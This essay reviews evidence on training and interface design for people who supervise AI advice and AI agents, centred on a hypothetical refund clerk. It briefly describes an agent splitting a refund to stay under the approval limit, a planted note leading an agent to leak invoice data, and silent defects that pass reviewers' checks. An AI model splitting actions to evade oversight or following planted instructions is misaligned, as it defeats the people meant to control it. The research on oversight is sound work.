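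The way the study assigned students is a bigger weakness. The researchers couldn't randomise, so which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable. They analysed the results as if each student had been assigned separately. If one class had a better science teacher, that would look like an effect of the workshop, and the usual tests would overstate its certainty. The study also lost 46 of its 162 students. Of these, 27 had attended the workshop but missed the test, and the other 19 didn't finish all six problems. That left 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 who hadn't.

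Even so, I expect a clerk would get more from two hours of this kind of training than from five minutes of reading about limitations, mostly because the students practised deciding what to do next.

That is a guess, since nobody has compared the two formats directly.

### When both groups get the training

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice after.

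People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes. Their final rankings were worse when it repeated more of those mistakes. A clerk could cause the same problem by asking an agent to confirm that she has the right account instead of asking which account is right.

The researchers randomly assigned 28 people to general lessons on prompting and 32 to lessons on sycophancy, which taught them to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. Everyone first watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy, so the experiment can't show how either course compares with no training.

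The lessons on sycophancy had no detectable effect on the accuracy of people's final rankings, or on how many of their errors GPT-4o repeated. GPT-4o did become less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it. The abstract calls this a significant improvement in the AI's advice, which overstates the result because the advice still included the wrong items. The experiment measured the quality of the final decision, but not discrimination or caution.

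### Short texts and disclaimers

Some earlier experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI advice, which would be an improvement in discrimination. They also cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, though this could reflect only greater caution. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated systems in such experiments differently from ChatGPT. Another possible explanation is that warnings work better when they specify the situation in which the AI fails.

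General warnings about AI mistakes have worked poorly. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports that such warnings failed in a randomised trial on clinical decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI as a source of information but didn't reduce the influence of AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning. People can apparently become more sceptical of AI in general and still believe a particular false claim it makes.

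### AI literacy and overconfidence

Courses make people feel more literate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults who had role-played a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's limitations also felt better informed about how to use it wisely, but they then made slightly worse decisions about when to use it.

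Knowledge tests can also mislead. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed trainees from the US Navy and community colleges through a course for users of AI. Their scores rose on the end-of-unit quizzes but did not rise significantly on two separate tests of AI literacy. An organization that relied on the quizzes alone would have seen only the improvement. The groups were small, with 13 trainees in the first, so the study could have missed a modest gain on the separate tests.

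It is less certain whether feeling literate makes people worse overseers. Abdelghani, Sauzéon, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) studied 63 French students aged 14 and 15. According to slides by Oudeyer (2025), those who claimed to know ChatGPT's strengths and limits well got worse results, and the students were generally overconfident. The later workshop study didn't find this. Among its 116 students, the correlation between answers to a questionnaire about AI and scores on the science problems was 0.01. The questionnaire also asked about trust and usefulness, so it didn't measure confidence alone, but the result gave no sign that confident students did better or worse.

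A similar claim comes from the experiment with Greek teachers. Teachers who rated their technological literacy highly deferred more to the AI's harsh grade than to a colleague's, while the others showed no clear difference. Monash University presents the confident teachers as the least likely to challenge the AI, but Goulas and colleagues warn in the paper that differences between subgroups should be treated cautiously. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. The median teacher also rated herself at 4 on a scale that stops at 5, so the comparison is between very confident teachers and others who were mostly only somewhat less confident.

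Other studies suggest the opposite. Puppart and Aru cite research by Horowitz and Kahn in which people who knew more about AI were less prone both to follow it too readily and to dismiss it too readily, which suggests they were better at telling when it was right. They also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues of clinicians choosing treatments. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment the AI recommended as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. As summarised, this result shows only that the clinicians who reported more familiarity were more cautious, because agreeing with an AI isn't a mistake when the AI is right. Neither study assigned people to learn about AI, and people who already know a lot about it probably differ from others in many ways.

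These findings give managers good reason not to choose an agent's supervisor by asking who feels most comfortable with AI, though the evidence doesn't establish that AI literacy causes overconfidence.

Knowing the work may protect people from AI mistakes more than training in AI does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

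More experienced radiologists were clearly better at resisting the AI's mistakes, though more than half of the experts' answers were still wrong. Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not be what made the difference. The accuracy figures also don't show whether experts were better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones or just more cautious about accepting any of them. But the result fits the fieldwork in the fruit-fly laboratory, where people needed to know about flies to catch the agent's error.

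### From six cases to an agent's queue

In most of these experiments, people had a much easier task than the clerk in the earlier example. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case. In the groups that saw planted errors, half of the cases contained one, and in both school studies half of the suggestions were bad. Someone who sees a mistake in every second case has good reason to stay alert. The clerk had ten seconds for most requests, and one in every 1,000 was harmful.

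A course that taught her to open the order record could do better than these experiments suggest, because many refund errors can be caught by checking a fact in that record, while a diagnosis takes judgement.

The larger gap is that every participant judged advice, and none did the other jobs that supervising an agent involves, such as setting its permissions or stopping it. The chatbots were also old, and current models would probably solve the Estonian puzzles.

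Most participants were volunteers, and some were paid, so they weren't much like staff on a compulsory course, either. The French workshop came closest to mandatory training because it took place during school hours.

None of these studies measures how staff supervise an AI agent after mandated training, and no other published study seems to. Anthropic's experiment had testers supervise an agent but didn't compare trained testers with untrained ones. The trials of AI literacy training that did make this comparison only studied people taking a chatbot's advice.

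## Practising on failures

A trainer can tell a clerk that her AI refund agent makes mistakes, or she can approve a bad refund in an exercise and then see what she missed. Employers call both training, but the effects may be very different. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, twenty hours of instruction didn't protect doctors from planted errors.

Telling staff about failures may do less than letting them practise on failures, because people base their trust in a machine largely on their own experience of it. A clerk who opens every order record will almost always find nothing wrong. Each check takes time and skipping one rarely causes harm, so she learns not to check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop in which good advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of consequences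 reduces checking further. They expected a failure to start a much stronger loop in the opposite direction, with less trust and more checking.

### Warned or caught out

Manzey's group in Berlin ran several experiments on this in which participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could check the aid by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

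In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people trained on this task. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. But about a fifth of all participants still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different failure, the missed alarm. They trained 24 engineering students, warned them all that the diagnostic aid could fail, and urged them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten practice faults, and an experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

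| | Only warned | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no alarm showed | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The warning alone did little to help people with their first missed alarm. By the second, the warned group had caught up, presumably because they had now seen the aid fail. So the exercise mostly let people learn this earlier, when a mistake was harmless. That is worth more to the clerk than to these students, because she rarely gets feedback as clear as theirs, where a neglected fault soon pushed the simulated cabin out of its normal range.

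Practice with missed alarms did not help people catch wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from their group's earlier work. Wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more carefully, but not to watch more closely when no alarm showed. They conclude that training has to include failures of every function that people rely on. The clerk relies on her agent to send the right requests and to send everything that needs approval. If she has practised only on bad requests, she may not notice when an agent splits a £240 refund into two payments of £120, because no approval request reaches her.

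These percentages are rough because each group had about a dozen people. Manzey and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave everyone five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The difference is 16 percentage points, and by a rough calculation the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 29.

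Students who had seen the early failure regained much of their trust as the aid diagnosed the next 20 faults correctly, but they kept checking. They opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Because people check readings to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one, this suggests that seeing the failure made students better at telling them apart, not just more suspicious.

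But checking wasn't always enough. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five couldn't correctly recall what the readings had shown. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A shop that measured only how often its clerks opened the order record would miss this problem.

### What later studies changed

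A later experiment with the same kind of task also found limited transfer from one kind of failure to another. The 45 participants trained for three and a half hours and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses. Differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test.

Newer evidence on warnings is more favourable than the Berlin results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which 616 participants classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Telling people how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to follow its bad suggestions than telling them how often it was right. A general warning about errors and bias also gave some protection. Even so, people with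 the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone.

Warnings may have helped in that study because participants only had to see whether dark or light cells were more common, so anyone who looked properly could spot a wrong suggestion. The clerk also has to know where to look. Older evidence also supports instruction. *Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection, describes a study in which people who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than a control group.

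Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The review can be reconciled with the experiments, which share an author with it, if practice includes encountering failures, not just spending more time with a working machine, and if the aim is to reduce the bias, since none of these experiments eliminated it. Manzey and colleagues cite the review when they suggest using automation failures in training.

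### Practice with AI

Few studies have applied these ideas to modern AI, and most of them don't measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigates whether training can efficiently teach people to work with AI agents on shared tasks. In Lange, Zhang and colleagues' *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, people learned an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Those who received early guidance on using the AI's help worked with it much more robustly than those who learned at their own pace. Good teamwork should help a supervisor, but it isn't the same skill as catching a partner's mistakes, and someone could become better at delegating to an agent while becoming less inclined to doubt it.

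Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, came closer to giving people first-hand experience of automation bias. They gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy rose overall, but 26 students got worse while 65 improved. Both groups reported being influenced by the chatbot more than students whose accuracy didn't change. So they could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped.

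Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion with the students, and this result would be a good way to start it. The result isn't evidence that the exercise works, because it comes from comparing each student's rankings before and after using the chatbot, not from comparing students who had done the exercise with students who hadn't.

Research on people who oversee coding agents suggests that practice should include silent defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compares these defects, which pass the checks that people can see, with blatant ones, which fail them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study of 36 people who were confident in their work but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them. A clerk who practises only on blatant errors, such as a £2,400 refund for a kettle, could get a perfect score without learning to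 find silent ones.

### What pilots do

Airline pilots regularly practise handling failures. European rules normally require them to pass a check with their airline every six months, usually in a simulator that reproduces the cockpit and much of the aircraft's motion. For instance, an instructor may simulate an engine failure during take-off, and the crew has to keep control of the aircraft and work through the problem. A pilot who doesn't meet the standard has to retrain and pass before flying passengers again.

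Pilots practise repeatedly in simulators, on failures that feel real, and can't pass just by attending. A yearly awareness course has none of these features. Airlines don't randomly assign pilots to go without simulator training, so nobody can say exactly how much it contributes to aviation's safety record. But the method fits the results of the Berlin experiments well.

A known weakness of this practice is that it may not prepare people for failures they don't expect. Casner, Geven and Williams, in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their standard training. When the emergencies were presented as they were in training, the pilots responded well and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Pilots who know what is coming practise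 the response but get little practice at recognising the problem, which is most of the clerk's job.

A full-motion simulator can cost more than $10 million, and airlines also pay for instructors and for the days when pilots aren't flying. No shop would spend close to that much on refund training. But the clerk already works at a screen, so a copy of her queue would be a nearly perfect simulator at a tiny fraction of the price.

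The six-month interval makes sense because unused skills fade. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice their performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that would put the average person at about the 8th percentile of the newly trained. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical and speed-based ones.

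The clerk's daily work won't prevent this, because approving good refunds doesn't give her practice at recognising bad ones. The Berlin experiments can't show how long a drill would protect her, since the checking that persisted lasted about two hours. Manzey and colleagues note that such effects take months or years to develop in real workplaces.

### A drill for the refund desk

Other industries already build tests into ordinary work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. Airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind on the people who review agents' work at AI companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*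 (2026) recommends putting synthetic failures and replays of near misses into the approval queue to see whether overseers catch them.

The following drill for the clerk is a design that follows from this evidence. Nobody has tested it as a programme.

1. **Collect the agent's errors.** The shop starts with complaints and known faults, such as lookalike accounts and false claims that a request is with Finance. Someone also reviews a random sample of refunds that nobody questioned, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends for estimating misses, because the errors that everybody overlooked are the best material.
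2. **Hide them properly.** Each seeded error should pass the checks that clerks make out of habit. If they all compare the amount with the price, the amount should be right and the account wrong.
3. **Pair each error with a harmless request that looks odd.** One customer might have two accounts for a good reason. Without such pairs, a clerk could get full marks by refusing anything unusual.
4. **Put one pair a day into the real queue.** Clerks know that the shop does this, but not when. The payment system recognises the planted requests and blocks them, so no money moves and no customer waits.
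5. **Give feedback within seconds.** If the clerk approves the bad request, the screen shows her the record that would have exposed it. If she refuses the harmless one, it shows her why the request was fine. It also confirms correct decisions.
6. **Practise the other jobs separately.** Once a month, on a copy of the system, the agent splits refunds to stay under the limit or starts paying one account repeatedly. No approval request appears, so the clerk has to notice the totals, pause the agent and tell the right person.
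7. **Keep changing the errors.** The shop retires kinds that everyone catches and brings in new ones. It also holds one kind back from practice and uses it only as a test, to find out whether clerks have learned to check or have just memorised a list.

For the last step, the shop needs a way to decide what counts as a new kind of error. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a scheme that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, so that trainers can design better scenarios. For refunds, it might be useful to separate errors that show in the request itself, errors that show only in another record, and errors that produce no request.

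The shop would also need a pass standard that counts both hits and false alarms. One pair a day gives about 20 seeded errors a month. If a clerk catches ten of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 30% and 70%, a range far too wide for ranking colleagues or deciding who keeps the job. Several months of results, or results from the whole desk, would be more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also suggests a simple comparison between how often reviewers overrule the machine and how often it is known to be wrong. This would identify people who never overrule a machine that makes mistakes, and so aren't really reviewing it.

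### Would it be worth the trouble?

The most worrying objection to the drill is that phishing simulations, which also plant errors and correct people immediately, cut failures by only 1.7 percentage points in the hospital trial. The drill would run daily instead of monthly, teach people who passed as well as those who failed, and cover the clerk's main task rather than an interruption to it. These differences give reason to hope for a larger effect, but a sensible shop would start with a random half of its clerks and compare them with the rest.

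Cost is easier to estimate. Two planted requests and their feedback might take five minutes a day, or about 19 hours a year. The larger expense comes from the clerk checking everything more carefully after a successful drill. If she spends 20 seconds on each of her 200 daily requests instead of ten, that adds another 128 hours. At £15 an hour, the total comes to about £2,200 a year. If each bad refund loses £240, she would have to stop nine more a year to cover that. These figures are all invented and leave out the work of preparing the errors. But stopping nine more is plausible if she sees 46 harmful requests a year and catches about six. If her agent made a tenth as many mistakes, the drill would almost certainly lose money unless those mistakes did serious harm.

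Staff may also resent the drill. A planted error can feel like a trap, especially if a manager sees the score, and anti-harassment training shows that people can react badly when a course treats them as suspects. The shop could reduce this problem by announcing the drill, including managers in it, and using early results only for practice. But a pass standard has to have some consequence, so some pressure will remain. Announcing the drill can also affect the results, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests therefore probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.

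The agent may change every month, whereas a pilot's aircraft stays much the same for years. An update could fix the problem with lookalike accounts but introduce a fault that nobody has seen, and the Berlin results suggest that practice on the old fault wouldn't help much with the new one. After each update, the shop could rerun its collection of old cases, drop the errors that the agent no longer makes, and review a larger sample of live refunds for the first week or two. That would keep the drill current for faults the shop has found. To catch faults it hasn't found, the clerk would have to rely on a general habit, such as comparing each request with the order record, and it is much less certain that a drill can teach that.

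## Changing the work instead of the worker

A clerk who has practised on every known error may still approve a bad refund because she had only ten seconds to look at it. On one view, most oversight failures come from how employers arrange the work, so money spent on courses would do more good if spent on redesigning the job. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites two older versions of this view. Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the monitoring they are worst at, and Green argued in 2022 that when policies require people to oversee government algorithms, in practice those people rubber-stamp the results.

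Suppose the clerk has time to check one refund request in five properly, and recognises half of the bad ones she checks. She catches 10% of bad refunds. A perfect course would raise that only to 20%, because she still wouldn't check the other four-fifths of requests. Enough time to check every request would raise it to 50% with no training. If her screen doesn't show whose account the agent is paying, or she has no authority to refuse a refund, neither the course nor the extra time will help until the shop changes that.

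These figures are invented. If the clerk had enough time, knowledge would become the constraint, and the same perfect course would raise her catch rate from 50% to 100%. So the argument favours design over training only where time, authority or the interface limits oversight more than a lack of knowledge does.

### What a better approval screen can do

The interface is the easiest of these constraints to study, because researchers can give different people different screens. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did this with requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file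 name looks ordinary, so even an expert couldn't spot the problem from the request alone.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The figures for discrimination and caution are again rough.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (c, lower is more cautious) | Median time |
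|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

The fullest screens seem to have made people both more cautious and better at telling bad requests from good ones. At the shop's rate of one harmful request in 1,000, moving from the first screen to the last would mean refusing about 190 more good refunds for each additional bad one stopped. That is a lot, but fewer than the 600 or so refused after the imaginary course that only made the clerk suspicious.

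Most of the improvement came from supplying missing facts. A better arrangement of the same facts cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise. The better screens also took longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take the clerk about an hour and 50 minutes. A shop that installed the last screen but gave her only ten seconds per request would get little benefit from it.

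Other displays have done less well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong, so a display can create false confidence just as a training certificate can. One possible cause is that the display put green ticks beside requirements the agent hadn't met.

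A simpler idea is to show how reliable the AI is. The nudge trial gives 72 doctors with AI training advice from ChatGPT-5.1, either plain or with the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence level for each case. The general accuracy figure resembles the disclaimers that have worked poorly elsewhere, while the colours indicate which cases deserve a closer look. The nudge improves oversight only if it helps doctors tell correct advice from incorrect advice, rather than just making them more cautious, and the overall diagnostic score can't separate these two effects.

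*Engaging with AI* (2025) offers some support for the colours. People in the study followed correct suggestions more and wrong ones less after they could see the AI's confidence levels. Everyone had already worked with the AI without confidence levels, so practice may explain part of the change, but people who got visual explanations instead improved only slightly over the same period. A confidence display also depends on the AI reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If the refund agent picks the wrong customer's account with high confidence, the clerk will see a reassuring colour beside it.

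### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Some were randomly assigned to make a diagnosis, see the AI's suggestion and then reconsider. The others saw the suggestion before making a diagnosis and later reconsidered with it hidden.

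The researchers called people deferential if they were right only on cases that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 percentage points among the public, a difference that could be due to chance. Among doctors who also saw a language model's explanation, the increase was 19 points. The measure is crude, since each person saw only two or three wrong suggestions and may have gotten those cases wrong because the cases were hard.

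Final accuracy didn't differ in either group by whether people saw the AI's answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the order as mattering almost as much as expertise. The AI was right in about four-fifths of cases, and the benefit of deferring to it in those cases can offset the damage when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues report that people who saw the AI's answer first did worse when it was wrong, so the order matters more to an overseer, whose job is to catch those cases.

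According to the same account, doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI gave them bad advice. But without AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which *Cybernetic and Epistemic* summarises, found that making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this. The clerk's screen could show her the complaint and the order, ask whether she would pay, and only then show what the agent proposes. Doing this for all 200 requests would mean doing the agent's job again. Doing it for the 20 riskiest, at two minutes each, would take 40 minutes.

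### Tools and courses for the same behaviour

The fairest way to compare design and training is to test both on the same people, as Lain and colleagues did in their phishing study. Besides the training page that made employees more susceptible, they tested a warning banner above the simulated phishing emails. The third of employees who saw no banner took 2,994 dangerous actions, and the third who saw a short, generic banner took 998. Those who saw a longer banner listing what was suspicious about the email took 893, which wasn't significantly fewer than with the short banner.

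A one-sentence banner cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, a much larger effect than training had in the hospital trial by Ho's team. But the company could place its banners perfectly because it had sent the emails itself. A real filter misses some phishing emails and flags some legitimate ones, and the study didn't measure whether people wrongly ignored legitimate emails with a banner. A banner on suspicious refunds would also need software that can recognise them.

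A second comparison comes from opioid prescribing, though the study's methods were weaker. In October 2018, California began requiring prescribers to check a state database of patients' past prescriptions before prescribing a controlled drug. At the same time, a 24-hospital health system added to its electronic records an alert that linked to the database. Shenoy, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Postoperative Opioid Prescriptions Before and After Implementation*, studied 93,760 of the health system's surgical patients.

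The average number of tablets prescribed after general surgery fell by 10.5% that quarter, on top of the decline already under way. But surgeons could skip the database check if they prescribed no more than five days' supply, which is 20 tablets at one every six hours. The median prescription after gallbladder removal fell from 25 tablets to exactly 20. After caesarean deliveries it fell from 30 to 20, but surgeons switched to a stronger drug, so the median total dose didn't change. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that surgeons were partly avoiding the alert, and they can't separate the alert's effect from the law's. They also had no comparison group, so another policy introduced that quarter could have contributed.

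Laws alone seem to have done less. Xiang and Shah (2022), in *Changes in opioid or nonopioid pain treatments*, summarise a study of 7.7 million insured adults that compared 13 states with others before and after new opioid laws, including mandatory database checks and prescription limits. The share of patients who received an opioid changed by less than 1%, and the supply by less than a day. *Association Between State Opioid Prescribing Cap Laws and Receipt of Opioid Prescriptions* similarly found no clear change in the dose or duration of children's prescriptions in 33 states that set limits.

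These results are compatible with the Californian one, because the hospital study counted tablets among patients who received an opioid, while the study of adults looked mainly at whether they received one. The contrast fits the idea that an interruption at the moment of prescribing changes prescribing more than a written rule does. The federal opioid course changed risky prescribing by less than a percentage point, but nobody tested it against the alert.

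Reminders have often improved care elsewhere in medicine. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that 14 of 18 reviews of reminders alone reported better care. Only four of the 11 reviews that reported on patient outcomes found a positive effect.

### Audit and feedback

Employers can also measure each person's work and show them the results. The latest edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) covers 292 randomised studies of this approach in health care. The median gain in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of results ran from zero to 8.6. The mean gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

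This is no better than the courses in Cochrane's other review, where the median was 4 points and the mean 6.8. The two reviews cover different trials, so they can't show which method is better, but they don't support the idea that feedback is far more effective than teaching. The methods also overlap, since 56% of the groups in the feedback studies also received some education.

Feedback seemed to work better when it covered the individual's own work, compared it with that of the best performers, and came with a plan for improvement. These patterns mostly come from comparing different trials, so they are suggestive. For the clerk, they would mean a regular list of her mistaken approvals next to the results of the best clerk on the desk. At the rates in the earlier example, she approves about 40 harmful requests a year, so the list would average less than one entry a week even if the shop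 found every mistake. Seeded errors would give her much more feedback.

### Redesigning the refund desk

Some of the clerk's problems can be solved without human judgement. If the agent splits a £240 refund into two payments of £120 to avoid her approval, a daily limit per customer would stop it even if nobody on the desk knew about the trick.

However, people are reluctant to set firm limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading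 private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The people who set rules blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action and 54% in the group with the screening model. Yan added participants to the rules group later, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The rules group had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered. Such rules work even when the supervisor is in a hurry, but someone has to set them in advance.

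Yan's experiment also compared having people judge every action with having them judge only those a screening model referred. The model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. People approved 46% of the unwanted actions when they saw only those ten, compared with 40% when they judged all 18. So removing nearly half of the requests didn't make people more careful with the rest. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short to test whether people tire, which is the main reason for asking them less often.

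Making refunds reversible could help the clerk more than any warning. If the shop held each payment for three hours, she could review the log in batches and cancel bad refunds before the money left, whereas an audit would otherwise find them too late. The delay wouldn't help with a leaked note, which the customer would already have read, and holding every message for three hours would ruin the service. The case for delaying refunds is based on how refunds work, not on a trial. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that one developer relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes, and that 82% of those surveyed were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. These answers don't show whether such measures prevent losses.

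The evidence on review time is indirect. Volunteers with the fuller approval screens took longer and made better decisions, but they also had more information. The Estonian students who spent longer on each puzzle rejected more suggestions, both good and bad. Extra time probably helps only when reviewers have useful information to examine, so the shop should improve the screen and the schedule together.

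Authority to stop the agent is the hardest change to judge from existing studies. In the same survey, 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. But they were interrupting only their own work, whereas the clerk would be stopping everybody's refunds. A written rule letting any clerk pause the agent for 15 minutes without permission would be easy to try, and the shop could count how often the pauses were justified.

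### What design still needs from people

A defender of training can reply that someone has to understand the system to set its limits. The exemption in California's rule, for example, depended on the number of days' supply, so surgeons could meet it while prescribing the same total dose of a stronger drug. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes a similar point about closed-off workspaces, which let agents act without approval but protect people only if someone has configured them correctly. I think this reply is right, but it means that the person who sets the agent's permissions needs far more than an hour of general training, while the clerks may need less.

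Warnings also become less effective with repetition. Shenoy and colleagues cite reports that doctors override or ignore between 49% and 96% of alerts, and a third of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The banners in the phishing study appeared on only eight simulated emails in 15 months, so their success is weak evidence that a banner would work if the clerk saw it 40 times in a morning. Limits that the software enforces don't have this problem, because they don't depend on anyone's attention.

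The most serious objection is that good design can hide errors from people until they lose the skill to spot them. Suppose a filter stopped nine in ten of the 46 harmful requests that reach the clerk each year. She would see about five, all of which the filter had failed to recognise. With so little practice, she might miss them all, but only five would then get through, compared with about 40 before. The shop would still be better off unless those five were unusually harmful. But if an update broke the filter, all 46 would reach a clerk who had stopped expecting them, and the shop might not learn of the problem for months.

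### Whether training and design add to each other

In the example at the start, a perfect course added 10 percentage points when the clerk could check one request in five, and 50 points when she could check them all. In that case, combining training and design would achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Their effects could also overlap. If a screen displays the mismatched account in red, a course that teaches clerks to look for mismatched accounts adds little.

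Only a study that compares people who get neither, one or both can settle this. Lain's team did this for phishing, testing every combination of banner and training page. But in their headline results, they averaged the banner's effect over trained and untrained employees, and the training's effect over employees with and without banners, so those results don't show whether the training page did less harm, or some good, for people who also saw a banner.

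The nudge trial can't settle the question either, because all 72 doctors had AI training. In Cochrane's review of audit and feedback, programmes with more components had larger effects, which is encouraging, but those trials may have differed in other ways. Shenoy and colleagues suggest combining well-designed rules with education, but their study didn't test the combination. No published study of AI agent supervision seems to have tested training and a redesign separately and together.

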